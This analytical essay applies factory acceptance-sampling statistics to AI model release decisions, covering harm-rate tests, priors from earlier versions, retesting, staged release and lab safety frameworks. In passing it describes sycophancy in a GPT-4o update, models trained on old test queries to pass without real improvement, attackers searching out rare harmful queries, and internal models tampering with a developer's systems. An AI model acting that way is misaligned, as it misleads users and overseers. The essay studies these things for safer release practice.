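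A determined attacker poses a different problem because they do not draw queries at random. In the straight-line example, the riskiest query in a million produces a harmful response 1 time in 15. Ordinary users would hardly ever send it, but an attacker who found it could expect a harmful response after about 15 attempts, and could then share it. Jones and colleagues therefore limit their forecasts to people who do not adapt their queries to the model. Similarly, the statistical guarantee for a safety filter in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does not cover an attacker who keeps sending variants of a request.

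A lab can search for harmful queries itself before release. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and can also miss failures that would occur because it looks in the wrong place. Finding a harmful query proves that a weakness exists. If the search finds none, the lab can't estimate the failure rate or put an upper limit on it unless it knows how its search compares with those of real attackers.

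The last difficulty is a harm so grave that one occurrence outweighs all the other harms the test counts. Suppose a model answers ten million queries a day and has a 1 in 10 billion chance per query of contributing to a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 31%. If a disaster is a million times as bad as a minor harm, this risk adds as much expected harm as 365,000 minor harms a year, equivalent to one minor harm per 10,000 queries.

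Ruling out such a rate by counting would take about 30 billion clean queries. A tail forecast needs far fewer, but Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful response were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error of that size in the harm rate would put the yearly chance anywhere from about 2% to over 99%. For harms of this kind, a lab needs evidence that doesn't come from counting responses, such as whether the version has the knowledge to help cause the disaster.

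## Using evidence from earlier versions

The tests described so far take almost no account of a lab's past releases, but a lab that updates a model usually has months of results from earlier versions. A buyer who has taken parts from one factory for years would use such a record to decide how strictly to inspect the next delivery.

### How factories treat a series of lots

Factory standards use the record through switching rules, which change the sampling plan according to how recent lots have done. The Department of Defense set out three levels of inspection in 1989:

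| Level | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | At the beginning | When the record calls for one of the other levels |
| Tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row | Five lots in a row pass, or five in total fail and inspection stops |
| Reduced | Ten lots in a row pass with few defects, and production is steady | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular |

Tightened inspection has a stricter limit, and reduced inspection takes a smaller sample. If inspection stops, it resumes only after the producer has corrected the problem. The international rules are similar, but reduced inspection can begin only when a running score reaches 30, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. In the 2026 edition, ISO added a further step that lets customers of consistently good producers skip inspection of some randomly chosen lots.

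The rules are meant to influence the producer as well as protect the buyer. In the 1999 edition, ISO described the rejection of lots as "economic and psychological pressure" on a supplier to keep its average quality within the acceptable limit.

This pressure takes time to work. Suppose normal inspection tests 80 items and allows two defects, while tightened inspection allows only one. If all of a supplier's lots are 3% defective, 57% of them pass normal inspection and 30% pass tightened inspection. On average, tightened inspection begins after about five lots, and all inspection stops about seven lots later. By then, about five of the twelve bad lots have passed. *Inspection by Attributes* (Hobbs, 1987) points out that the true operating characteristic curve is a composite of the two plans' curves, so neither curve alone describes the buyer's protection.

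A factory that ships one lot a day ships twelve lots in twelve days. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At that pace, twelve versions would take more than two years.

### Whether model versions form a series

Another obstacle, besides speed, is that ISO applies the switching rules to each production process separately. *MIL-I-12822C(MU)*, a US military specification for rocket parts, treats a lot as homogeneous if one manufacturer made it in one unchanged process, from the same drawing. A sample represents only the quantity the inspector drew it from, and nothing made before or after. The government may overlook a change to the process or drawing only if the change does not affect matters such as safety or performance.

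By this standard, a retrained model starts a new series, because retraining is meant to change performance. OpenAI says that each GPT-4o update involved new post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour, and often combined many small adjustments. A lab might continue the series after changing server hardware, but even that change needs checking, since OpenAI suspected that a difference in the software generating the responses caused the largest errors in its replayed conversations.

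The safer choice is one of ISO's plans for isolated lots, which give the supplier no credit for its record on earlier lots. The 1985 edition of these plans included a procedure for cases where the supplier regards a lot as one of a series but the buyer receives it alone. A lab and a hospital are in much the same position when the hospital adopts a single version of the lab's model.

A lab can still claim that its versions have something in common. On this view, the process is the lab's whole way of building models, and each version is one item it has produced. Five versions are then a sample of five, even if each has given millions of responses.

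### How much testing a good record saves

In 2004, Meeker and Escobar proposed counting past observations so that a new test could be smaller. They called this a reliability assurance test, which is another use of the word "assurance". Under a uniform prior, 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires 29,955 clean queries in total. If 20,000 clean queries from an earlier test count in full, the new test needs only 9,955.

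Counting old results in full makes sense if the model version is the same. If the model has changed, the old results describe a different model, and a lab that counted them in full could release any successor to a well-tested model without testing it. DOT&E advises testers to weight past data by its relevance to the new test. If each old query counts as a tenth of a new one, the 20,000 old queries replace only 2,000 new ones, but the choice of a tenth still needs its own justification.

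A hierarchical prior instead treats the harm rates of all the versions, old and new, as separate draws from one population, and the lab uses the old versions to learn what that population is like. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes models of this kind that assessors have used in the nuclear industry. Extra data on one old version can only make that version's rate more certain, so the number of old versions limits how much a lab can learn about the next one.

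Suppose, as before, that every version has a harm rate of either 1 in 100,000 (good) or 1 in 10,000 (bad), and that live traffic has shown which kind each earlier version was. Nobody knows what share of the lab's versions are bad, so the prior is that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the next version is bad is then (bad versions so far + 1)/(all versions so far + 2). This is one in two with no earlier versions, and one in seven after five good versions and no bad ones.

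The table gives the number of clean queries that a new version needs for a posterior buyer's risk of 5%. The last two columns allow for a chance that the lab has changed its methods so much that the record no longer applies, in which case the chance of a bad version goes back to one half:

| Earlier versions | Record certainly applies | 10% chance that it doesn't | 30% chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
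| None | 32,715 | 32,715 | 32,715 |
| 5 good | 12,807 | 15,759 | 20,509 |
| 4 good, 1 bad | 22,534 | 23,676 | 25,837 |
| 20 good | 0 | 7,132 | 16,004 |

Five good versions cut the test by 61%. One bad version among the five removes half of that saving, and a 30% chance of an important change in training removes about two-fifths of it. The zero in the last row is worrying because it means the lab can release a version untested. This happens after 18 good versions, when the chance that the next one is bad falls to 5%. If there is even a 10% chance that the record doesn't apply, the chance of a bad version before testing cannot fall below 5%, however long the record is.

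Littlewood and colleagues object to hierarchical priors for two reasons. An assessor has to state beliefs about every possible shape of the population, and it is hard to state beliefs honestly even for a single system. The old systems must also be similar enough to the new one, which is often difficult to show for software.

Khorate and Shirke (2018) address the second problem for manufactured products in *Bayesian sample size determination for product retesting after design change*. They observe that engineers often change a validated design and then retest it to the original specification without considering how large the change was. Their method takes the degree of change into account when setting the size of the new test. An engineer who has made a bracket slightly thicker can often say which failures this might affect, but a lab that has added a new reward signal to a model's training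 has much less basis for such a judgement, because the signal can alter responses on any subject.

*Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (Sieck and Kolsti, 2022), guidance from a US Air Force test centre, recommends that everyone involved agree on the prior before seeing any test data, and that testers repeat the analysis with a prior that contains little information. If the two priors lead to different decisions, the test is too small to settle the matter by itself. For example, if testing stops after 12,807 clean queries because the version's five predecessors were good, the posterior buyer's risk is 5% under the lab's prior but 24% for someone who ignores the record of earlier versions. Any test that stops as soon as a favourable prior allows will fail this check, but the check still shows the release committee how much of its confidence comes from that record.

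Using the record to choose what to test is safer. DOT&E says prior data should always help testers decide which operating conditions to include. If three earlier versions answered questions about medicines poorly, the lab should ask the fourth more of them, and it can do so without relaxing any limit.

### A version that is probably better

Developers usually have a simpler reason for confidence in a new version. They built it to improve on the old one. Regulators sometimes accept a form of this argument. Littlewood and colleagues mention the US Food and Drug Administration's simplified approval of medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to ones already on sale, and French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

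They asked how much such a belief helps if an assessor states only how probable it is that the new system fails no more often than the old one. As in other conservative Bayesian inference, they calculated the worst expected failure rate consistent with the stated beliefs and the test results. In their first examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is 1.04 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean tests and 1.00 in 1,000 after 10,000. More clean tests never bring it any lower, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude the possibility that the old system is exactly at the limit and the new one is exactly as good.

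A fuller description of the old system's likely failure rates lets the evidence count for more. The next table uses one of their examples, in which the old system's expected rate is about 100 failures per 100,000 demands. The figures are expected failures per 100,000 for the new system. The second column comes from a shortcut, which is to use the beliefs about the old system as an ordinary prior for the new one:

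| Clean tests of the new system | Old system's distribution as the prior | Worst case, certain it is no worse | Worst case, 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 13.8 | 23.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 11.4 |

The shortcut can be too optimistic, even though it assumes the new system is no better than the old one. After 100,000 clean tests, its answer is only about a third of the worst case for someone who is certain that the system has improved. A very bad system would almost never get through a long test without failing. If the developers have improved it into a mediocre one, it fails less often but is much more likely to pass the test, so a clean result is weaker evidence that the system is very good.

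The last column shows the effect of a 10% doubt. However many tests the new system passes, its worst-case rate stays above 8.6 per 100,000. The old system had only a 10% chance of a rate below that, and in the worst case the 10% doubt cancels exactly those favourable possibilities. In a nearly identical example, raising the belief from 90% to 99% lowers this floor from 10.5 to 1.0 per 100,000.

Littlewood and colleagues compare these results with a classical test at 99% confidence. Supporting a claim of 11.4 failures per 100,000 takes 40,394 failure-free tests by the classical method and 100,000 for the assessor who is 90% sure. Supporting a claim of 2.6 per 100,000 takes about 175,000 by the classical method and 100,000 for the assessor who is certain. The comparison is rough because the classical method gives a confidence limit, while the assessors' method limits the expected rate. It still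 suggests that an assessor must be nearly certain of an improvement before that belief shortens the test by much.

Few labs could justify that much confidence. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified such a belief, and they suggest 50% as a cautious figure for an ordinary bug fix. OpenAI's measurements are also evidence against high figures, because more than half of the 20 categories it tracked changed substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, some of them for the worse. If the categories were independent, a lab that was 90% sure about each of 20 categories would have only a 12% chance of being right about all of them.

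### Submitting a failed version again

A record also includes failures, and a lab under pressure to release may prefer to forget them. A version at p1 with a 5% chance of passing has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The lab can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and making each one stricter. The table does this for the plan that allows two harmful responses:

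| Attempts allowed | Chance that a version at p1 passes at least once, 62,960 queries each | Queries per attempt that keep this chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 62,960 |
| 3 | 14% | 77,300 |
| 5 | 23% | 83,800 |
| 10 | 40% | 92,500 |

A budget of ten attempts makes each test only 47% larger. The lab has to count every attempt, including those on candidates it later abandoned.

If the version hasn't changed between tests, it is better to combine the results. Suppose a version gives six harmful responses in its first test and two in its second. The second result alone is a pass, but the combined result is eight harmful responses in 125,920 queries. A single test of that size could allow only six at the same buyer's risk, so the combined result is a fail.

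Military buyers have long restricted the resubmission of rejected lots. *MIL-DTL-642E*, a specification for electrical connectors, requires tightened inspection for a resubmitted lot, and the contractor must disclose the earlier rejection. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, the contractor first has to remove the defective items, find the cause and change the process. The Department of Defense also did not count resubmitted lots under its switching rules, so a supplier could not improve its record by offering the same lot again.

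*MIL-PRF-19500P*, which covers semiconductors, has a stricter rule that a lab could copy. For several kinds of test, the manufacturer may resubmit a failed lot only once, after analysing every failed device and screening out the defect. The second sample is twice as large and allows no failures. For the zero-failure plan with 29,956 queries, the retest would have 59,912. An unchanged version at p1 would pass that retest with probability 0.25%, so the buyer's risk would rise only from 5% to 5.2%. For a version at 1 in 100,000, the producer's risk would fall from 25.9% with a single test to 11.7%, the chance of failing both tests.

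### Retraining against the failures

Labs normally retrain a model that has failed, which creates a new version with its own harm rate. Each new version should have its own test, and the buyer's risk in that test is still 5%. But if retraining doesn't help and ten candidates all have a harm rate of p1, there is a 40% chance that one of them passes and reaches the public.

Earlier failures should therefore affect how much a release committee trusts a later pass. Suppose a lab's first nine candidates were all bad. The hierarchical prior used above then gives a 10 in 11 chance that the tenth is bad too. If the tenth passes the test that allows two failures in 62,960 queries, the posterior buyer's risk is 34%. Good evidence that the latest retraining removed the cause of the earlier failures would reduce that figure. Similarly, a design change can make a good record less relevant to the next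 candidate.

The retest must also use fresh queries. Suppose a version's harm rate of 1 in 10,000 comes from 10,000 equally rare phrases, each of which triggers a harmful response every time. A test of 62,960 queries will contain about six of these phrases. If the lab trains the model to refuse those six, the harm rate falls by only 0.06%, but the new version gets a perfect score on the old test. A fresh sample would again produce about six harmful responses. The old test would also give a perfect score if the model had learned to refuse all 10,000 phrases, so it can't distinguish the two cases, but a fresh sample can.

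Using the old queries to choose among candidates causes a milder form of the same problem, even if nobody trains on them, because the chosen candidate may have been lucky on that set. A lab can avoid this by keeping one set of queries for development and drawing a new random sample for each release attempt. Ten attempts of 92,500 queries would use 925,000 past conversations, a small number for a service that receives millions a day. Fresh sets are much harder to produce when experts must write each prompt. In that case, the lab could keep several sealed sets, open one per attempt and move it to the development collection afterwards.

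A retest after retraining also has to cover every class of harm, because retraining a model to give fewer dangerous answers may change how it responds to everything else. For a resubmitted factory lot, ISO lets the responsible authority decide whether to check all types of defect or only those that caused the rejection. The narrower check can be reasonable there, because removing cracked lamps does not change the remaining ones.

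### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because of a fault that its release tests did not cover. It began the release on April 24, 2025, and completed it the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

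Most offline evaluations of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user results, a decision it later called wrong. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so a larger sample would not have helped.

The case also shows the risk of relying on evidence from an earlier version because a change seems small. The update combined several adjustments, including better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A lab that tested each adjustment separately and added up the results would have missed this,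 so labs need to test the version with all the changes.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its release tests and committing to block releases over behavioural problems even when it can't measure them exactly. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which in effect means that a new version gets no automatic credit for its predecessors' records. The previous version's record was still valuable in April 2025, because OpenAI restored that version and the record applied to it in full.

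## Building a go or no-go rule

To turn a test into a release decision, a lab has to set a limit, decide who accepts the risk of a wrong result, and plan for what happens after release. The leading labs already have release rules in writing, but their limits mostly concern what a model can do rather than how often it causes harm.

### What the labs' limits measure

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Before release, a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*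 uses "critical capability levels" similarly. When a model reaches one, this leads to a review of whether the safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, combines a roadmap of safety goals with regular risk reports and external review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that when a model reaches the automated-research threshold, the company must pursue the relevant roadmap goals, but the goals themselves are not hard commitments. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

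None of these thresholds is a harm rate with a stated α and β, and conclusions about risk are often given in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind as "very unlikely" in its headline claims. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised one grade from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Outsiders can see that the grade rose, but not how many incidents would raise it to "moderate".

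Labs do measure rates. OpenAI forecasts them from replayed conversations, and Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. It reports that requests breaking Anthropic's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. If that share applies to the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, which is consistent with a true rate between a third of and 2.3 times the reported rate. The figure also counts requests rather than harmful responses, so it helps estimate how often people try to misuse the model, but a release limit also needs the share of attempts that succeed.

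In the most prominent recent no-go decision, Anthropic's chief executive announced on November 30, 2026 that the company would pause general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and could extend that delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A sampling plan could help decide when the filters are good enough, provided the lab chose the limit before measuring them. Each improved set of filters would need its own test.

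The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows a limit on harm rates but does not require one. Its safety chapter requires companies that sign to define and explain acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. Any risk tiers they use must be measurable and based on capabilities, but may also include a model's propensities or estimates of risk. Companies must add a safety margin and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Their criteria could include a maximum harm rate with stated error risks, but each company would choose the numbers.

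### Who the buyer is

*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* (Uhlig, Colson and colleagues, 2025) defines the consumer in acceptance sampling as whoever accepts or rejects the lot. This may be a retailer, a manufacturer buying parts, or an official checking food at a border. The same bad items cause different losses for each. A retailer loses sales and may have to pay for a recall, while a state also counts illness and lost economic output.

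When a company releases a model, one of its own committees normally takes the buyer's role of accepting or rejecting the lot. Users have some say because they can stop using the model, but a person whose employer adopts it may not have that choice, and a bystander whom someone defrauds with its help has no say. Someone outside the company therefore has to represent the buyer if buyer's risk is to have the same meaning as it does in a factory.

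A regulator, or another body acting for the people who would bear the harm, should set p1 and β. The lab can set p0 and α, because it loses out when a good version fails. A lab that wants a lower α can get it by paying for a larger test, without changing p1 or β, so these choices conflict less than they seem to. The public also has some interest in α, because people lose the use of a good model that fails.

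Current law mostly lets the producer set the buyer's numbers. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, a different category from general-purpose models, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that choosing an acceptance threshold partly means choosing which errors people should have to bear. They expect the EU's technical standards to cover procedures and leave the thresholds to providers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies. European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

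Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In the November essay, Amodei proposed that government be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls, given the current science of risk assessment. That is true of the gravest harms, but for a common harm that graders can recognise, a published p1 and β would leave much less to argue about when the decision is made.

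Liability is another way to make a lab take account of harm to others. Amodei wants companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough alone, because the incentives aren't aligned. Liability may also discourage a lab from writing down the harm rate it was willing to risk, because a future plaintiff could quote that number.

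### Choosing a plan by expected cost

The customary risks of 5% and 10% are conventions. Uhlig and colleagues object that a decision based only on risks tends towards doing nothing, since a lot that never ships harms nobody. They choose n and c to maximise expected utility instead. With m items in a lot, h of them bad, the utility is

- B · m − D · h − C · n if the buyer accepts the lot, and
- −C · n if the buyer rejects it,

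where B is the benefit from an item, D the damage from a bad one and C the cost of testing one. Ignoring the cost of testing, accepting is worthwhile when the share of bad items is below B/D. In their example, a retailer makes €0.44 on each apple and loses €0.80 on each blemished one, so a lot breaks even at 55% blemished.

Now suppose a model version will answer a billion queries before a successor replaces it. Each response is worth one cent, each harmful one does $2,000 of damage, and each test query costs one cent. The responses are worth $10 million in total, and the break-even harm rate is 5 in a million. A good version, with a harm rate of 1 in a million, does $2 million of damage, so failing it forgoes a net benefit of $8 million. A bad version, with a harm rate of 10 in a million, does $20 million of damage, so passing it causes a net loss of $10 million.

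If 80% of candidates are good and 20% are bad, the expected loss from wrong decisions and testing is 0.8 · α · $8 million + 0.2 · β · $10 million + the cost of the test:

| Rule | α | β | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back every version | 100% | 0% | $6.4 million |
| Release every version untested | 0% | 100% | $2.0 million |
| 299,572 queries, none harmful | 25.9% | 5.0% | $1.76 million |
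| 629,600 queries, at most 2 harmful | 2.6% | 5.0% | $274,000 |
| 2.1 million queries, at most 8 harmful | 0.03% | 0.1% | $25,000 |

The zero-failure test is barely better than releasing everything, because it rejects so many good versions. The last plan is close to the cheapest possible. When a query costs a cent and a mistake costs millions, the customary risk levels are far too high, and tripling the number of test queries saves more than it costs.

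The result depends heavily on whose losses are included in the table. Suppose the lab collects the whole benefit but pays only $100 of each $2,000 harm, and other people bear the rest. The lab then makes $9.9 million from a good version and $9 million from a bad one. It would make the most money by releasing both without a test, even though the bad version causes twice as much harm as benefit. This is the strongest reason not to let the producer choose p1 and β alone.

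Putting a price on harm is difficult, even for people with good intentions. Uhlig and colleagues suggest using a day's average wage as a common unit. If bad meat puts someone in hospital briefly, at a cost of 5 units, and the profit on the item is 0.1 units, then D is 50 times B. They also offer a shortcut, in which a retailer that expects 10% of apples to be bad can set D at ten times B, so that a lot of the expected quality breaks even. A lab should not copy this shortcut, because a worse record would let it assume that each harm does less damage.

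The cost of failing a version is also uncertain. A lab may need only a short delay to fix it, and investors don't always react badly to caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November 30 announcement, according to Nolan, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a pause costs. The method works best as a check on whether any plausible prices would justify a conventional plan. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, the answer depends almost entirely on the price someone puts on it, so setting a separate limit is more honest.

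### How others approve new software

Makers of automated cars also have to approve one software version after another. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) plan tests that measure disengagements, which occur when a car detects a failure and its driver has to take over. A plan sets the number of cars, the days each one drives and the number of disengagements allowed. Their prior comes from two years of public road tests in California, mainly Waymo's.

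They extend the basic sampling plan in two ways. First, to handle competing aims, they calculate each plan's consumer's risk, producer's risk, chance of acceptance and length, and discard any plan that another equals or beats on every count. The people in charge then compare the tradeoffs among the remaining plans and choose one. Second, they add another model for software that changes during the test, in which the failure rate can fall over time. If the software stays the same, the rate is constant and disengagements follow a Poisson process, much as harmful responses do in a long series of queries.

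Counting disengagements is a weakness because a disengagement, as defined here, requires the car to detect its own failure. A car that detects neither a pedestrian nor its own mistake adds nothing to the total until a crash. A lab would make the same error if it relied on a model to report its own harmful responses.

Waymo's guidelines, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), treat the decision to approve a release as an assessment of the risk that remains in a candidate version. Reviewers consider statistical evidence about collisions, engineering analysis and how the company manages safety, and named people are responsible for the approval. A lab could copy this arrangement, in which a good result on one measure can't make up for an unacceptable result on another.

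The US Food and Drug Administration addresses a different problem, which is how much a product can change before it needs approval again. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI medical device describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what their effects might be. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as each meets the criteria in the plan. Any other change may need a new review.

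The plan uses whatever measure suits the device, such as the share of tumours that a program detects. It adds to the statistics mainly by fixing the acceptance criteria before anyone has results to defend. A lab could use such a plan for narrow changes, such as adding blocked phrases to a filter, with a shorter test agreed beforehand. It should still apply the full rule to a retrained model.

### A complete rule

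Suppose a regulator sets p1 at 1 in 100,000 for major harms, with a buyer's risk of 5%, and the lab aims for a rate of 1 in a million. If people send ten million queries a day, the lab's target rate still means ten harmful responses a day, compared with a hundred at p1. The basic plan tests 629,600 queries and allows two failures, which gives a producer's risk of 2.6%.

Because replayed conversations can understate harm, the lab might allow for forecasts that are five times too low. A version at p1 would then show a rate of 1 in 500,000 in the test. Ruling out that rate with two failures allowed takes about 3.15 million queries, which cost $31,500 at one cent each. A fivefold margin would still not have covered OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low.

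The extra queries are cheap, but the stricter limit is not. If the forecasts are in fact accurate, a version at 1 in a million will produce about three harmful responses in 3.15 million queries and fail 61% of the time. The lab could restore the balance with a test of 15.7 million queries that allows 22 failures. It could also let a small live release do part of the work:

| Test on replayed queries | Test on live queries | Good version fails | Version at p1 passes, accurate forecasts | Version at p1 passes, forecasts five times too low |
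|---|---|---|---|---|
| 629,600, at most 2 | None | 2.6% | 5.0% | 87% |
| 3.15 million, at most 2 | None | 61% | under 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 15.7 million, at most 22 | None | about 5% | under 0.1% | about 5% |
| 3.15 million, at most 8 | 629,600, at most 2 | 3.1% | under 0.1% | 4.1% |

The third column assumes accurate forecasts. In the last row, the replay stops nearly every version with a visibly bad harm rate before it reaches any user. If the forecasts are badly wrong, the replay passes 82% of versions at p1, but the live test catches 95% of those. The live test needs no margin because it uses the real service and real queries, at least those from the first week.

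With that plan at its centre, the whole rule could run as follows:

1. Before the test, the lab and the regulator write down the definition of each class of harm, the stream of queries, the grader, all the limits and the number of attempts. If they allow more than one attempt, they tighten the limits so that the total buyer's risk stays the same.
2. The lab replays 3.15 million recent conversations, with people checking every response that the grader flags. The version fails if more than eight responses are major harms or if any is critical.
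3. Separate teams test whether the version has dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards withstand attack. The version fails if either result is unacceptable, whatever the counts in step 2.
4. The lab releases the version to a random 1% of users. It stops if it finds three major harms in the first 629,600 responses, or one critical harm at any point.
5. The lab then expands to 10% of users for a week and finally to everyone, checking a daily sample against a withdrawal limit.

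The table assumes a perfect grader. If the grader had a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, each stage would need about 11% more queries, and people would have to review about 3,500 false alarms in step 2.

### The gate for severe harms

Step 3 is necessary because counting critical harms in replayed queries can identify only a version with a gross fault. If none appears in 3.15 million replayed queries, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate of about 1 in a million. With the same fivefold allowance for forecast errors, the limit is about 1 in 210,000. At ten million queries a day, a rate at that limit would produce nearly 50 critical harms daily.

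The labs' existing thresholds are clearly useful here. If a version lacks the knowledge to help someone make a weapon, it hardly matters how many ways there are to ask, but if it has the knowledge, the decision depends on the safeguards, and testers have to search for ways past them. Anthropic has tried to find out how good its own testers are at this. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of having an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or exceed the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants, hundreds of outsiders who are offered rewards for finding weaknesses.

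The company built an automated system, compared its findings with those of bounties run from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and marked the goal complete on October 6. The comparison gives some value to a search that finds nothing, because it measures the system against what real people have found. It doesn't measure the system against a state with a large team, which was one of the attackers the goal was meant to cover. The company also has to fix the weaknesses it finds, and less than two months later it paused general releases until its filters improved.

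Even when a release rule is well designed, a developer and outside evaluators can disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator with extensive access to private data, agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sampling more responses wouldn't settle that dispute, which concerns what the models can do for AI research.

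Testing only at release is also too late for some harms. According to SC Media, Anthropic made heavy internal use of an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5 in August. A model in internal use can tamper with its maker's systems before any customer sees it. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. For harms that can occur before release, step 3 should come before internal use and again before release.

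### Staged release and withdrawal

At ten million queries a day, 1% of users would supply the 629,600 live responses in a little over six days. A version at p1 would produce its third major harm after about three days on average, and the lab would then stop. Those three harms would happen to real people, but the same version released to everyone would cause about a hundred major harms a day. This trade may be acceptable for major harms but not for critical ones, so the earlier gates have to deal with critical harms.

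The lab should choose the 1% at random, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts whose queries may not resemble other users'. It also has to decide beforehand how to count the same harmful response when one user draws it many times. Under a simple count, three successes by one persistent attacker would stop the release, even though they show one weakness rather than three independent failures. Stopping might still be right, but α would no longer be 2.6%.

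After the full release, the lab could grade 629,600 random responses a day and investigate whenever it finds three or more major harms in a day. If the true rate stays at 1 in a million, this would raise a false alarm about once every 38 days, like the daily check of live traffic described earlier. If the lab withdraws a version only after alarms on two consecutive days, it would needlessly withdraw a good one about once in four years. If the rate rose to 1 in 100,000, the lab would have a 90% chance of withdrawing the version by the end of the second full day. By then, users would have received about 200 harmful responses. A lab that found this too many could withdraw after a single day's alarm, but it would then withdraw a good version about every 38 days.

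When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, it could restore the previous version, but a lab that had already switched off its old version would have to choose between a bad model and none. The rule should therefore require the lab to keep the old version available until the new one has served everyone for some time. It should also specify who can order a withdrawal at night or on a holiday, since a limit has no effect if nobody can act on a breach until the next meeting.

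### Whether a number invites false confidence

The most serious objection to such a rule is that people will trust it too much. A release committee that reads "buyer's risk 5%" may forget that the figure covers only the harms someone defined, in queries like last month's, as judged by one grader. The GPT-4o update would have passed every step before the live release if nobody had listed sycophancy as a harm. A fixed limit also gives the lab a target, and staff under pressure may work on passing the test instead of making the model safer.

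A correct average can hide a high failure rate in a small group. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could score about as well. Similarly, suppose a version has an overall harm rate of 1 in a million queries, and all the harm falls on people in a mental health crisis, who send 1 query in 1,000. The harm rate for their queries is then 1 in 1,000. The AI Act's documentation rules require makers of high-risk systems to give accuracy levels for relevant groups as well as overall, and a release rule should do the same.

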